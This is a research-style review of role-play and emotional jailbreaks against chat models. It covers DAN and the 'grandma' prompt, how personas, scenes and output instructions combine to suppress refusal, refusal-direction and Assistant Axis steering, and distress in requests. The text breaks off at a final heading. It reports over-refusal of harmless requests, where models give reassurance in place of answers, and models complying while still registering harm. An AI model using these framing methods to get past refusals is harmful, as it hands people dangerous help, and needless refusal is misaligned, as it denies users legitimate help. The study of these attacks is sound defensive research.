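# Role-play and emotional jailbreaks, and why a single reframed prompt works unreliably

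## What role-play and emotional jailbreaks are

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Role-play and emotional jailbreaks need no technical skill. The user states the harmful request plainly but asks the model to answer as a character, for a story, or because someone is grieving or in danger. Internet users were trading such prompts within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the method still works on some models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with openly published weights for the industry consortium MLCommons and found that role-play and template prompts were among the most effective techniques tested.

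### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, including a chemistry manual or a villain's monologue, but it has no settled habit of answering questions, let alone declining them.

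The developers then train it to follow instructions, mostly on examples of requests paired with good answers. They also train it to refuse some requests. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. The developers then adjust the chat model towards answers that score well. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for poison, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. The same process also rewards the model for doing what users ask, and *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces jailbreaks to the conflict between these two aims.

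This training gives a model a tendency to refuse. The model writes its reply by drawing one token after another from a probability distribution, so a refusal is at best very likely, and no line of code prevents the model from complying.

The system prompt involves no training. It is a text that a company putting a model into a product usually writes, which the model reads before the user's first message and the user normally does not see. It can give the assistant a name and a tone and add its own prohibitions. But it is still only text, and the model takes it in through the same input stream as the user's words, as Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) point out in *PrompTrend*.

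The effect of the training is easiest to see in a model that lacks it. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested six models on questions that OpenAI's usage policy ruled out, with no jailbreak attached. Dolly, an early open model with no training from human feedback, answered 85.7 per cent of them. The other five answered between 41 and 60 per cent. The policy at the time also covered legal and financial advice, which helps explain why those rates are so high. One of the five, Vicuna, had no feedback training of its own either, but its developers had trained it on the output of a model that had such training, and it picked up some of that model's tendency to refuse.

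### The request and its framing

The word "jailbreak" comes from software security, where it means removing the restrictions a manufacturer has put on a device. For language models, Yu and colleagues describe a jailbreak as text that, when placed before a query the model would otherwise decline, gets the model to answer. The query is the request, and everything else in the prompt is its framing: the persona, scene, plea, and tone.

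This division is useful because a researcher can hold one half fixed and vary the other. *Say It Differently* (2025), for example, puts the same questions in polite, flattering, sorrowful or fearful wording. Maple and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale, sending 264 harmful prompts to the eight models unchanged and then again after transforming them with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent. The rate for the unchanged prompts was more than half the rate under attack, so a study that reports only the higher figure overstates the effect of the framing.

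Framing can also backfire. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 wrote political campaign emails when asked directly but declined when the same request was inside a jailbreak prompt, because the prompt's persona had a different job and the model stuck to that job.

A role-play or emotional frame doesn't mean a user is hostile. When Shen and colleagues mapped prompts by meaning, most jailbreak prompts were close to ordinary ones about games, players and stories. Novelists and people in real distress write similar prompts, so a filter that checks only the framing will have trouble distinguishing them from jailbreaks.

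### Four types of framing

The most common type assigns the model a persona without rules, such as a criminal, an amoral adviser, or a supposed second version of the model running in a special mode. Yu and colleagues gathered 448 prompts from forums and websites. Of these, 218 asked the model to simulate some other AI and another 141 asked for a character or an imagined situation, together four fifths of the collection. When they edited one very successful prompt, renaming the persona hardly changed the success rate, but deleting either the statements about its lack of morals or those about never refusing cut the rate by almost half.

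A fictional or professional scene changes the question more than the speaker. The request becomes a piece of dialogue, a plot point, a move in a game or a task at work. *Foot In The Door* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes detectives and police officers from lawless characters because their jobs give them a legitimate reason to talk about crime.

Users can also claim an authority or purpose in the real world, without any fiction, for example by saying that the question is for research, that this is a safety test, or that they are an administrator. These prompts tend to be short. Yu and colleagues found only ten that relied on a stated purpose, and they averaged 40 words, against 253 for role-play. Their rarity suggests that forum users thought little of them, but those users may have been wrong. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 master's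 students attacked a small Italian model on nine tasks, and a harmless-looking purpose was the only technique used in at least one successful attack on every task.

In an emotional appeal, the user offers distress, urgency, affection or grief as a reason to help. Wang and colleagues distinguish displays of strong feeling from invented emergencies in which someone will be harmed unless the model answers. They count threats and lavish praise as displays of strong feeling, though threats don't appeal to sympathy and probably deserve separate treatment. Giarrusso and colleagues classify emotional appeals as persuasion, alongside appeals to logic and expert opinion. Yu and colleagues have no category for them, perhaps because few forum prompts from 2023 relied on feeling alone.

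Real prompts often mix these types. Most of the students' conversations needed more than one label, and a single message can contain a persona, a scene and a plea. The four types are therefore better for describing parts of a prompt than for classifying whole prompts.

### Two neighbouring kinds of attack

In some attacks, the user disguises the request with a cipher, a rare language, deliberate misspellings or Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), hoping that refusal training never covered text that looks like that. A framed request remains legible to any reader or filter. In the student challenge, conversations that used personas or fiction succeeded 15.1 per cent of the time and those that used encoding or obfuscation 9.4 per cent, against 6.4 per cent for simply asking. The encoding figure is based on thirteen successes and a single model with seven billion parameters,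 which is small by current standards. Gasmi and colleagues also found that psychological techniques succeeded more often than technical ones on nine commercial models.

A staged attack uses several messages or steps, and later ones can depend on the model's earlier answers. A single-prompt attack consists of one message, and the judge assesses one reply. Either can involve role-play, so the word "role-play" in a paper's results does not show which kind the researchers tested. Maple and colleagues allowed only single messages. The students' conversations averaged about three attacking messages each, so their 15.1 per cent is not a figure for a single prompt.

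### From "Do Anything Now" to the first collections

The best-known persona prompt, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, told ChatGPT to speak as a second character who was not bound by OpenAI's rules. Tech Monitor dates its first appearance to December 2022. The earliest copy that Shen and colleagues found was posted on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and a month later variants were circulating on other Reddit forums and the messaging platform Discord. New versions of the original stopped appearing in October 2023, which the researchers tentatively attributed to OpenAI's repeated patching. DAN prompts were still in use in the student challenge, where they succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations.

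The "grandmother" prompt of 2023 asked a chatbot to comfort the user in the voice of a dead grandmother who used to talk about dangerous chemistry at bedtime. Kotaku reported an example from the social network Mastodon that targeted Clyde, a chatbot that Discord ran on OpenAI's technology. The OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), an entry dated 19 April in its register of AI incidents, lists instructions for an incendiary weapon, an illegal drug and malware among the results. The prompt became famous for its absurdity, but it also illustrates both role-play and emotional jailbreaks because it combines a persona, a domestic scene and an expression of grief.

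Researchers started collecting jailbreak prompts that same spring. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) sorted early examples into three types and ten patterns, and all but two of the prompts involved some form of pretending. Shen and colleagues built a much larger collection, drawing 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Most came from amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 79 per cent did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The average jailbreak prompt was 555 tokens long, 50 per cent longer than an ordinary one.

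They then tested 55 prompts, five from each of the eleven largest clusters of similar prompts, on 390 prohibited questions, five times each. On GPT-3.5, the average prompt succeeded 68.5 per cent of the time and the best one 99.8 per cent. Five prompts succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, the success rates of 71 per cent of the prompts fell below 10 per cent. But the new version's safeguard seems to have depended heavily on exact wording, because changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent.

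### Results that do not agree

A success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that a grader marks as getting harmful compliance, meaning a reply that gives real help with the request. The grader, or judge, can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model.

Published success rates for role-play and emotional framing range from a few per cent to above 90 per cent. The table lists some of them alongside those from *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025), a study of requests recast as narratives.

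| Source | What the researchers tested | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasmi and colleagues | 198 prompts from online communities, each altered in 71 ways | Nine commercial models | 2.0% |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Personas and fiction, over several messages | One small Italian model | 15.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | Forum prompts in five categories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM-2 | 20–29%, by category |
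| *Jailbreak Mimicry* | Narrative framings of 72 cybersecurity requests | Gemini 2.5 | 25.0% |
| Shen and colleagues | 55 forum prompts, before the November 2023 update | GPT-3.5 | 68.5% on average |
| *Jailbreak Mimicry* | Narrative framings of 72 cybersecurity requests | GPT-OSS | 93.1% |

Some of this difference arises because the studies use the same name for different things. The 2.0 per cent figure from Gasmi and colleagues covers ciphers and other technical alterations as well as psychological ones. Yu and colleagues counted every reply short of an outright refusal as a success, even one with no useful content, and a stricter rule would have lowered their numbers.

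But success rates still vary widely when much more is held constant. The two rows from *Jailbreak Mimicry* differ only in the model, and they are 68 points apart. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran one science-fiction template on the same 50 requests against three open models, with a single reply to each request. When they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the template succeeded on 48 to 78 per cent of requests, depending on the model. When a language model graded how specific and convincing each answer was, the range was 30 to 50 per cent. When a classifier trained on human preferences judged the replies, the template had no successes on any of the three models.

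## How role-play framing weakens refusal

An explanation of why role-play works has to show why a model answers a request placed within a persona or scene when it can understand the same request and would refuse it on its own.

### Two weaknesses in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train chat models. In one, which the paper calls competing objectives, training to follow instructions and pretraining can both work against refusal. Yu and colleagues also describe the conflict between refusing and following instructions. If a prompt contains harmless-looking instructions about how the reply should sound, instruction training makes the model more likely to obey them. Once the reply has begun in a willing tone, pretraining makes the model more likely to continue, because in ordinary text people rarely agree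 to something with enthusiasm and decline it in the next sentence. When the researchers reversed one prompt's instructions about the form of the reply and left the request unchanged, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25 per cent to zero.

The other weakness is called mismatched generalization. A model picks up abilities in pretraining that safety training never covers, and disguised requests rely on those abilities. GPT-4, for example, could follow requests written in Base64 and answered some harmful ones that it refused in plain English. GPT-3.5 mostly could not read Base64, so it did not answer the harmful requests.

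Wei and colleagues classify role-play jailbreaks as a case of competing objectives. The DAN prompt gives dense instructions for playing a character and specifies the format of the reply, while the request stays in plain English, where safety training should work best.

Their own results show that this can't be the full explanation. They tested four popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website on 32 requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. The most effective prompt succeeded on 97 per cent of requests with GPT-3.5, 75 per cent with GPT-4 and none with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Two others worked about half the time on GPT-4. On Claude, one of these always failed and the other succeeded on 9 per cent of requests, although the paper's text gives a success rate of zero for all role-play prompts. The fourth prompt failed on both GPT-4 and Claude when sent as a user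 message, but succeeded on 53 per cent of requests when the researchers put it in GPT-4's system prompt instead.

Anthropic had also trained Claude to predict text and follow instructions, so Claude had the same conflict of objectives. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to targeted training, citing evidence that Anthropic had taught Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude seems to have learned to react to the framing itself, because it refused even a harmless control question inside these prompts, an example of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). If so, whether role-play works depends partly on which examples the developers included in safety training, which makes it a problem of generalization as much as of competing objectives.

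The 2023 account also does not establish what happens between the model reading the request and starting its reply. A persona might keep the model from detecting the harm, or the model might detect it and answer anyway. Wei and colleagues could not examine the internals of GPT-4 or Claude to find out, and they described their confirmation as indirect.

### The refusal direction

Researchers can study open models more closely because anyone can record their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If harmful and harmless requests produce points in different regions, the line from one region to the other gives a direction, and researchers can measure how far along it any new prompt lies.

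Arditi and colleagues (2024) identified such a direction for refusal. Zhong and Li (2026) used the same method in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They ran 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests through a model, averaged the activations at the last token for each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes refusal more likely, and removing it makes refusal less likely. Researchers call this steering, which changes the model's behaviour without changing the prompt.

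Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two sets of requests could reflect the harm in the request, the model's tendency to refuse, or both. Role-play helps distinguish these possibilities because it keeps the harmful request but removes the refusal.

### Tracing a request through a role-play prompt

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed harmful requests through four small open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They took 920 requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless version of each that kept the topic, grammar and output format but dropped the harmful goal. They placed both versions in four framings: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise (a simulated attack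 that tests defences) and a historical case study.

A military briefing changes a model's activations whatever the request is. Putting both twins in the same briefing controls for this, so any difference between their activations comes from the request.

Without framing, the models refused between 41.0 and 99.4 per cent of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the test set. With framing, they refused between 0 and 10.4 per cent, averaged over the four versions.

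The researchers then compared activations at two places in the prompt. One was the request itself. The other was the short run of formatting tokens that marks the start of the assistant's turn, which is the last thing a model reads before it writes. At each place they averaged the activations for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless twins. Let *u* be that difference for unframed requests and *w* the difference for the same requests inside a framing. The score, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

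score = (*w* · *u*) / (*u* · *u*)

where the dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. A score of 1 means that the harmful and harmless versions differ as much along the original direction as they did without the framing. A score of 0 means that they no longer differ along that direction at all. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score at the request "harmfulness retention" and the score at the start of the reply "refusal transfer".

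On AdvBench, when framing turned a refusal into some other reply, harmfulness retention at the request was 0.75 to 0.80 in the later layers, but refusal transfer at the start of the reply was only 0.09 to 0.14. When the model still refused, refusal transfer was 0.26 to 0.30. HarmBench showed the same pattern with somewhat higher numbers. Harmfulness retention was 0.79 to 0.85, and refusal transfer was 0.17 to 0.25 when framing removed the refusal and 0.35 to 0.40 when the model still refused. The researchers call this weakening between the request and the start of the reply safety-relay attenuation.

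Even the requests that were still refused had scores far below 1. The framing seems to have weakened the signal nearly everywhere, and the outcome seems to have depended on how much of it was left. That would help explain why small changes to a prompt can change the result, although the scores are averages over groups of requests and do not show how close any single request was to a different outcome.

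Two features of the design make the contrast look sharper than it is. First, these models process text from left to right, so output instructions that come after the request cannot affect the activations at the request, which explains part of the gap between the two places. Second, the framings are unevenly represented in the comparison with surviving refusals. Of Gemma's 67 surviving refusals on AdvBench, 54 came from the historical framing and none from the academic one. The larger Qwen model never refused a framed request, so it has no comparison group.

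To test whether the weaker signal causes the loss of refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations at the start of the reply. Adding back the missing difference restored refusal, and in the best settings it did so for every request in the group. When they removed the corresponding direction from unframed requests, the model stopped refusing up to 96.8 per cent of the requests it had previously refused. The researchers computed these edits from the same requests on which they tested them, and they treat the results as exploratory. Still, the prompts did not change, so the activations at that point can affect whether the model refuses.

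### Why a framing depends on its parts

Each of the four framings has a persona, a scene around the request, and output instructions that set the task and the rules for the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 requests and counted harmful compliance separately from refusal. The table gives their averages for three of the four models.

| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
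|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scene | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Output instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scene | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and output instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scene and output instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each part of the framing has little effect on its own. The persona adds about 4 percentage points to harmful compliance, the scene adds 5, and the output instructions add 12 or 13. If these effects simply added up, the full framing would produce about 36 per cent harmful compliance, less than half the observed rate.

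Most of the effect therefore comes from combining the scene with the output instructions. Averaged over all four models, adding the scene to the output instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the output instructions to the scene raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4. Plausibly, the scene makes the harmful material seem to belong in the reply and the instructions ask for it in detail, so each has little effect without the other.

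A user who copies a role-play prompt but leaves out a passage that looks decorative may lose most of its effect. Averaged across three models, a prompt with a scene and output instructions gets harmful compliance on 65.8 per cent of requests. The rate drops to 26.4 per cent without the scene and to 19.3 per cent without the instructions, which is not far above the rate for a bare request. The full framing is less sensitive to omissions. Removing any one part of it still leaves harmful compliance at half of requests or more. Yu and colleagues nearly halved a persona prompt's success by cutting one set of statements, which fits the same pattern.

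A change in the model could have a similar effect to deleting part of the prompt. If an update made a model less responsive to one kind of output instruction, the scene would lose the part it depends on, even with the same prompt. This is an inference, because Chowdhury and colleagues changed the prompts but not the models. They also removed whole passages, so the table does not measure the effect of replacing a few words. However, the differences between their framings suggest that wording matters. On AdvBench, the three models in the table refused 13 to 17 per cent of harmful requests in the historical framing and less than 1 per cent in the academic one.

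A model that does not refuse may still give no useful help. When prompts used only the persona and the scene, the models refused 23.6 per cent of requests and complied harmfully with 50.5 per cent. The remaining quarter of the replies included safe discussion, irrelevant text and fragments with too little substance to help anyone.

### What the edits cost

The researchers next looked for the parts of the model responsible for these effects. In Llama, three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in one layer had a large influence on the scene's effect. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt that lacked the scene, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. Inserting the scene's outputs into a prompt without one raised compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads alone do not reproduce the whole effect.

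It is less clear what the heads respond to, and it may be phrasing as much as meaning. One hypothesis was that they distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Swapping their outputs between prompts with those two instructions changed harmful compliance, but so did swapping them between different wordings of the instruction to analyse.

Steering activations back towards their average without the scene reduced harmful compliance in all four models, by between 13 and 72 points when no persona was present. The same kind of edit had less consistent effects with a persona. It also raised refusals of the harmless twins by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Lower harmful compliance therefore doesn't show that steering restored a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since a model that refuses nearly everything would also comply less.

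In the main comparison between framed and unframed prompts, the unframed prompts for Llama and Qwen included a standard system message describing the model as a helpful assistant, but the framed prompts did not. Some of the drop in refusal could come from the missing message. Gemma's prompt format has no place for a system message, so its prompts differed only in the framing. It showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply for lost refusals. The experiment on the separate parts kept the system message constant, so its results do not have this problem.

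### The Assistant Axis

Another line of research examines the character a model plays when it answers. A pretrained model can write in many voices, and chat training makes the helpful assistant the default. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a persona moves a model from that default.

The researchers used three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters and a list of 275 roles, including consultants, jesters, ghosts and pirates. For each role, they collected 1,200 replies by asking the same 240 questions under each of five system prompts. A language model checked which replies were in character, and the researchers discarded the rest. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a typical position for each role, and did the same for replies in which the model answered as itself. They then subtracted the average for the roles from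 the average for the default assistant and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

The result does not depend much on how the axis was defined. When the researchers used a standard statistical method to find the direction along which the roles differed most, they got a similar direction in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other, with the default assistant very close to the consultants' end. Steering two models that had no chat training towards the assistant end also made them describe themselves more often in supportive or professional roles, such as therapist or consultant. Chat training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from characters the model had already learned.

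Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks that paired harmful questions with system prompts assigning a persona likely to answer them, such as an extremist. The three models gave harmful replies to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of 1,100 such pairs, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when given the question alone. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis reduced the rate considerably. They usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and outright refusals rose only slightly. Steering the other way raised the rate of harmful replies a little.

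In another test, the researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked it something harmful in the next message. The further the role had moved the model from the assistant persona, the more harmful replies it gave, but the correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 leave most of the variation unexplained. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, yet the demon role led to more harmful replies. Leaving the assistant persona seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and the role then affects how likely it is.

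Ordinary requests can bring the model back toward the assistant end of the axis. In simulated conversations, the user's latest message was a good predictor of where the next reply would fall. Bounded tasks, technical questions and how-to requests kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away.

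In one conversation, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B the persona of a broker in inside information, and it consistently answered unethical questions. After a series of requests for explanations, including one about how a hobby investor should do research, its activations returned to the normal assistant range. When the researchers then asked another harmful question, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. Every run followed the same conversation, so the persona's influence had weakened enough that chance decided whether Qwen refused.

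This may also matter for single prompts. A role-play jailbreak often combines a persona, which moves a model away from the assistant end, with a practical how-to request, which moved it back in these conversations. The balance between the two could differ between requests, which would partly explain why a persona works for some and fails for others. However, the conversation with the broker had many turns, so it offers only indirect evidence about single prompts.

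### Limiting how far a persona can move a model

Lu and colleagues used the axis to design a defence called activation capping. They recorded where activations normally fall along the axis and chose a minimum value. When an activation drops below the minimum, the method adds just enough of the assistant direction to raise it to the minimum. It changes nothing above the minimum, so a model already answering as the assistant should behave much as before.

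The best settings applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent, and the models did no worse, and on some tests slightly better, in instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

That reduction is useful but not a complete defence. If persona jailbreaks succeed at least 65 per cent of the time without the cap, a 60 per cent reduction still leaves more than a quarter of them working. The researchers also chose these settings after comparing many others on the same kinds of test, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. None of the four ability tests measures how well a model writes fiction or stays in character, the skills a limit on personas would be most likely to damage. In the broker conversation, the capped model still took on the role but declined or redirected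 the unethical questions.

### Whether the model registers the harm

The high score at the request in the Safety Relay study suggests that the model still distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one inside a framing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that this difference represents harm, which the score alone does not establish.

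To separate harm from refusal, they looked at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model answered was still close to the other harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. When the researchers removed the formatting tokens that normally follow a request, the models refused harmful requests much less often, which also suggests that refusal forms at those tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues compared nearly the same two positions, the end of the request and the end of the prompt.

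Each place gave its own direction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 the two directions were almost unrelated, with a similarity of around 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

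In a discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out a weakness in the test. Answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it, so the refusal direction might only be producing negative words. Zhao largely agreed, replying that the direction may work at a shallow level by producing the tokens a model has learned to use for refusing. The same doubt applies to any experiment that restores refusal by steering, because a model can apologize without assessing the request any differently.

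Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal fell overall on jailbreak prompts, while the harm signal stayed high for some of them. They built a detector that reads the harm signal. It correctly classified 75 per cent of the persuasion prompts that had got past the Qwen2 model, against 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Qwen2 therefore still contained the information needed to recognise most of these prompts, even though it had answered them.

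Qin and colleagues (2026) found that models in role-play sometimes complied even when their written reasoning acknowledged the safety risks, according to a summary by Chowdhury and colleagues. Qin and colleagues analyse this as moral disengagement, a term from psychology for the ways people excuse conduct they would otherwise condemn. Written reasoning is weaker evidence than activations in one respect, since a model can write a warning that has no influence on its answer. But like the other two studies, the finding suggests that role-play can stop a model from refusing even when the model still recognises the harm.

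This may not hold for all jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026), which also treats harmfulness and refusal as separate directions, reports that attacks suppress these directions before the reply begins. If some attacks also weaken the harm signal, they do make the request look less harmful to the model. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result, because they found a strong harm signal for only some jailbreak prompts. The two teams' findings may differ because they tested different attacks. A defence that detects jailbreaks by reading the harm signal would miss any prompt that suppresses it.

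### How a persona affects refusal

The studies of harm and refusal do not explain why playing a character would weaken the link between them. Zhong and Li tested the connection by steering Llama-3.1-8B toward a compliant persona. They derived a direction for the persona from contrasting system prompts and added it at layer 20. On 313 harmful requests, refusals fell from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent. But more than half of the replies were incoherent or otherwise degraded, so the steering damaged the model's writing as well as its refusals.

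The persona direction only weakly opposed the refusal direction, so it did not simply cancel it. Their similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in a Qwen model, where −1 would mean exactly opposed. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal but that the persona keeps it from reaching the reply. In support, they report that removing the persona direction restored refusal to 96.8 per cent, while removing a random direction had no effect. However, they removed the persona direction at the same layer where they had just added it, which largely undoes their own edit. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and that restored refusal to 85.9 per cent.

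The model also has to adopt a persona before the persona can have this effect. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a model with an evil persona in its prompt at first complied with no harmful requests, because its trained refusals outweighed the role. Steering that strengthened the active persona raised harmful compliance to 95 per cent, while the same steering applied to the ordinary assistant raised it to only 45 per cent. Many role-play prompts may fail because the model reads the description of a character but continues to answer as itself.

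*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removes the refusal direction and then changes the persona. In the OLMo model, the differences between personas in how often it complied with borderline requests shrank towards zero. This would be expected if personas act through refusal, but it could also be a ceiling effect, because compliance had risen from 75 to 100 per cent and no persona could raise it further.

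The relationship may also vary with a model's design. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared transformers, the design behind most current language models, with several alternatives. The direction that role-play framing added pointed away from refusal in the alternatives, but partly towards refusal in the transformers. Zhong and Li found a slightly negative relationship in two transformers, so the sign may depend on how researchers define the persona direction. In Falcon-Mamba, one of the alternatives, strengthening refusal alone left the attack's success rate at 38.0 per cent. Also suppressing the persona reduced it to 17.5 per cent. The combined method was much less effective on Mistral-7B, a transformer, where the attack's success rate fell from 86.0 to 51.0 per cent.

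The Assistant Axis and the Safety Relay study are harder to reconcile. If role-play works by moving a model away from its assistant character, the persona should be the most important part of a framing. But in Chowdhury and colleagues' framings, the persona added the least once the scene and output instructions were included. Lu and colleagues also found that analysts, researchers and examiners are close to the assistant end of the axis, yet Chowdhury and colleagues' framings, whose personas were analysts and officers, removed almost all refusals.

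The two studies may have captured different kinds of role-play. An extremist persona changes which character is answering, whereas a briefing or an exercise can keep a professional character and give it a task in which the harmful material seems to belong. The second kind is closer to the conflict between instructions and safety that Wei and colleagues described. Measuring where the four professional framings fall on the Assistant Axis would test whether the studies differ in this way. If the framings fall within the normal assistant range, activation capping would do little against them, because it acts only when a model leaves that range.

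## What emotional appeals do to a model's answers

The grandmother prompt of 2023 combined grief with role-play, so its success does not show that the grief helped. To measure the effect of emotion alone, researchers have to add it to a request and keep everything else the same.

Researchers have tested how emotion affects a model's answers in three ways, and people often cite the results interchangeably even though the effects differ a great deal. An emotional appeal comes from the user, while emotional priming is charged text earlier in the context that doesn't argue for the request. Steering changes the model's activations directly and needs no emotional text. Users' distress has mainly made models less useful on harmless requests, priming has slightly increased harmful compliance, and only steering has greatly reduced refusals.

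### Distress in the user's message

In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put first-person statements of distress in front of 512 requests from four public test sets, half of them harmful. The comparison version of each request opened with a calm statement of similar structure, so the two versions differed only in the feeling they expressed. They used half of the requests to develop a correction and reported results on the other half, 128 harmful and 128 harmless, for two open eight-billion-parameter models.

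| | Llama-3.1-8B, calm | Llama-3.1-8B, distressed | Qwen3-8B, calm | Qwen3-8B, distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.52% |
| Harmless requests refused | 18.2% | 21.4% | 5.7% | 22.9% |

These percentages are averages over test sets of unequal size, and the underlying counts are small. The 0.52 per cent corresponds to a single request. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 22 to 25 out of 128 on Llama, which could easily be chance, and from 8 to 27 on Qwen, which is much less likely to be chance.

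The experiment produced no evidence that distress works as a jailbreak, but it could have missed a small effect. With 128 harmful requests, a rise of one or two percentage points would mean one to three extra replies. The statements were also weaker than many real appeals because they expressed anxiety without connecting it to the request. A user who claims that someone will be harmed unless the model answers, by contrast, gives it a reason to comply.

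### Reassurance in place of an answer

One of the harmless requests was for a way to construct a fictional narrative that resembles a deception. Llama gave eight steps after a calm opening, but after a distressed one it declined and suggested a mental health professional or a trusted friend.

Miao and colleagues sorted replies to the distressed harmless requests into direct answers, sympathetic answers, explicit refusals, and replies that acknowledged the feeling but ignored the question. When the distress came in a separate opening sentence, only 5 of 128 replies on Llama and 10 on Qwen were of the last kind. The researchers then had Qwen rewrite the requests so that the distress ran through the question itself. Of the 124 harmless rewrites that passed a check, 34 on Llama and 36 on Qwen received only reassurance. Explicit refusals fell to 7 on Llama and 2 on Qwen.

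The study's main measure was supposed to count every reply without a real answer. It recorded failure rates of only 7.3 and 5.7 per cent on the rewritten requests, though about a third of them counted as unanswered in the four-way sorting. The study had no calm version of the rewrites, so some of those failures may have had nothing to do with distress.

When a distressed user asks a question, a kind response to their feelings can look like a complete reply even if it leaves the question unanswered. Training from human feedback probably encourages such replies, because raters are likely to prefer warmth towards someone who is upset. Safety training may also contribute by teaching models to direct people in crisis to professional help.

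The activations suggest that reassurance and refusal are partly separate. Distress shifted the activations for harmless requests slightly towards refusal, by 0.16 standard deviations on Llama and 0.21 on Qwen, and hardly shifted those for harmful ones. When the researchers reversed the part of this shift that lay in the activations most closely tied to refusal, refusals of harmless requests fell by only 0.5 points on Llama and 4.2 on Qwen. They had to make the correction twenty times as strong on Llama and ten times as strong on Qwen to bring the refusal rate down to 7.3 per cent on both. Even then, the number of reassuring replies to the rewritten requests fell only from 34 to 33 on Llama and from 36 to 31 on Qwen.

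In jailbreak studies, a judge that looks only for stock refusal phrases will count a reply as a successful jailbreak even if the model responds to the harmful request with nothing but sympathy.

### Emotional text before the request

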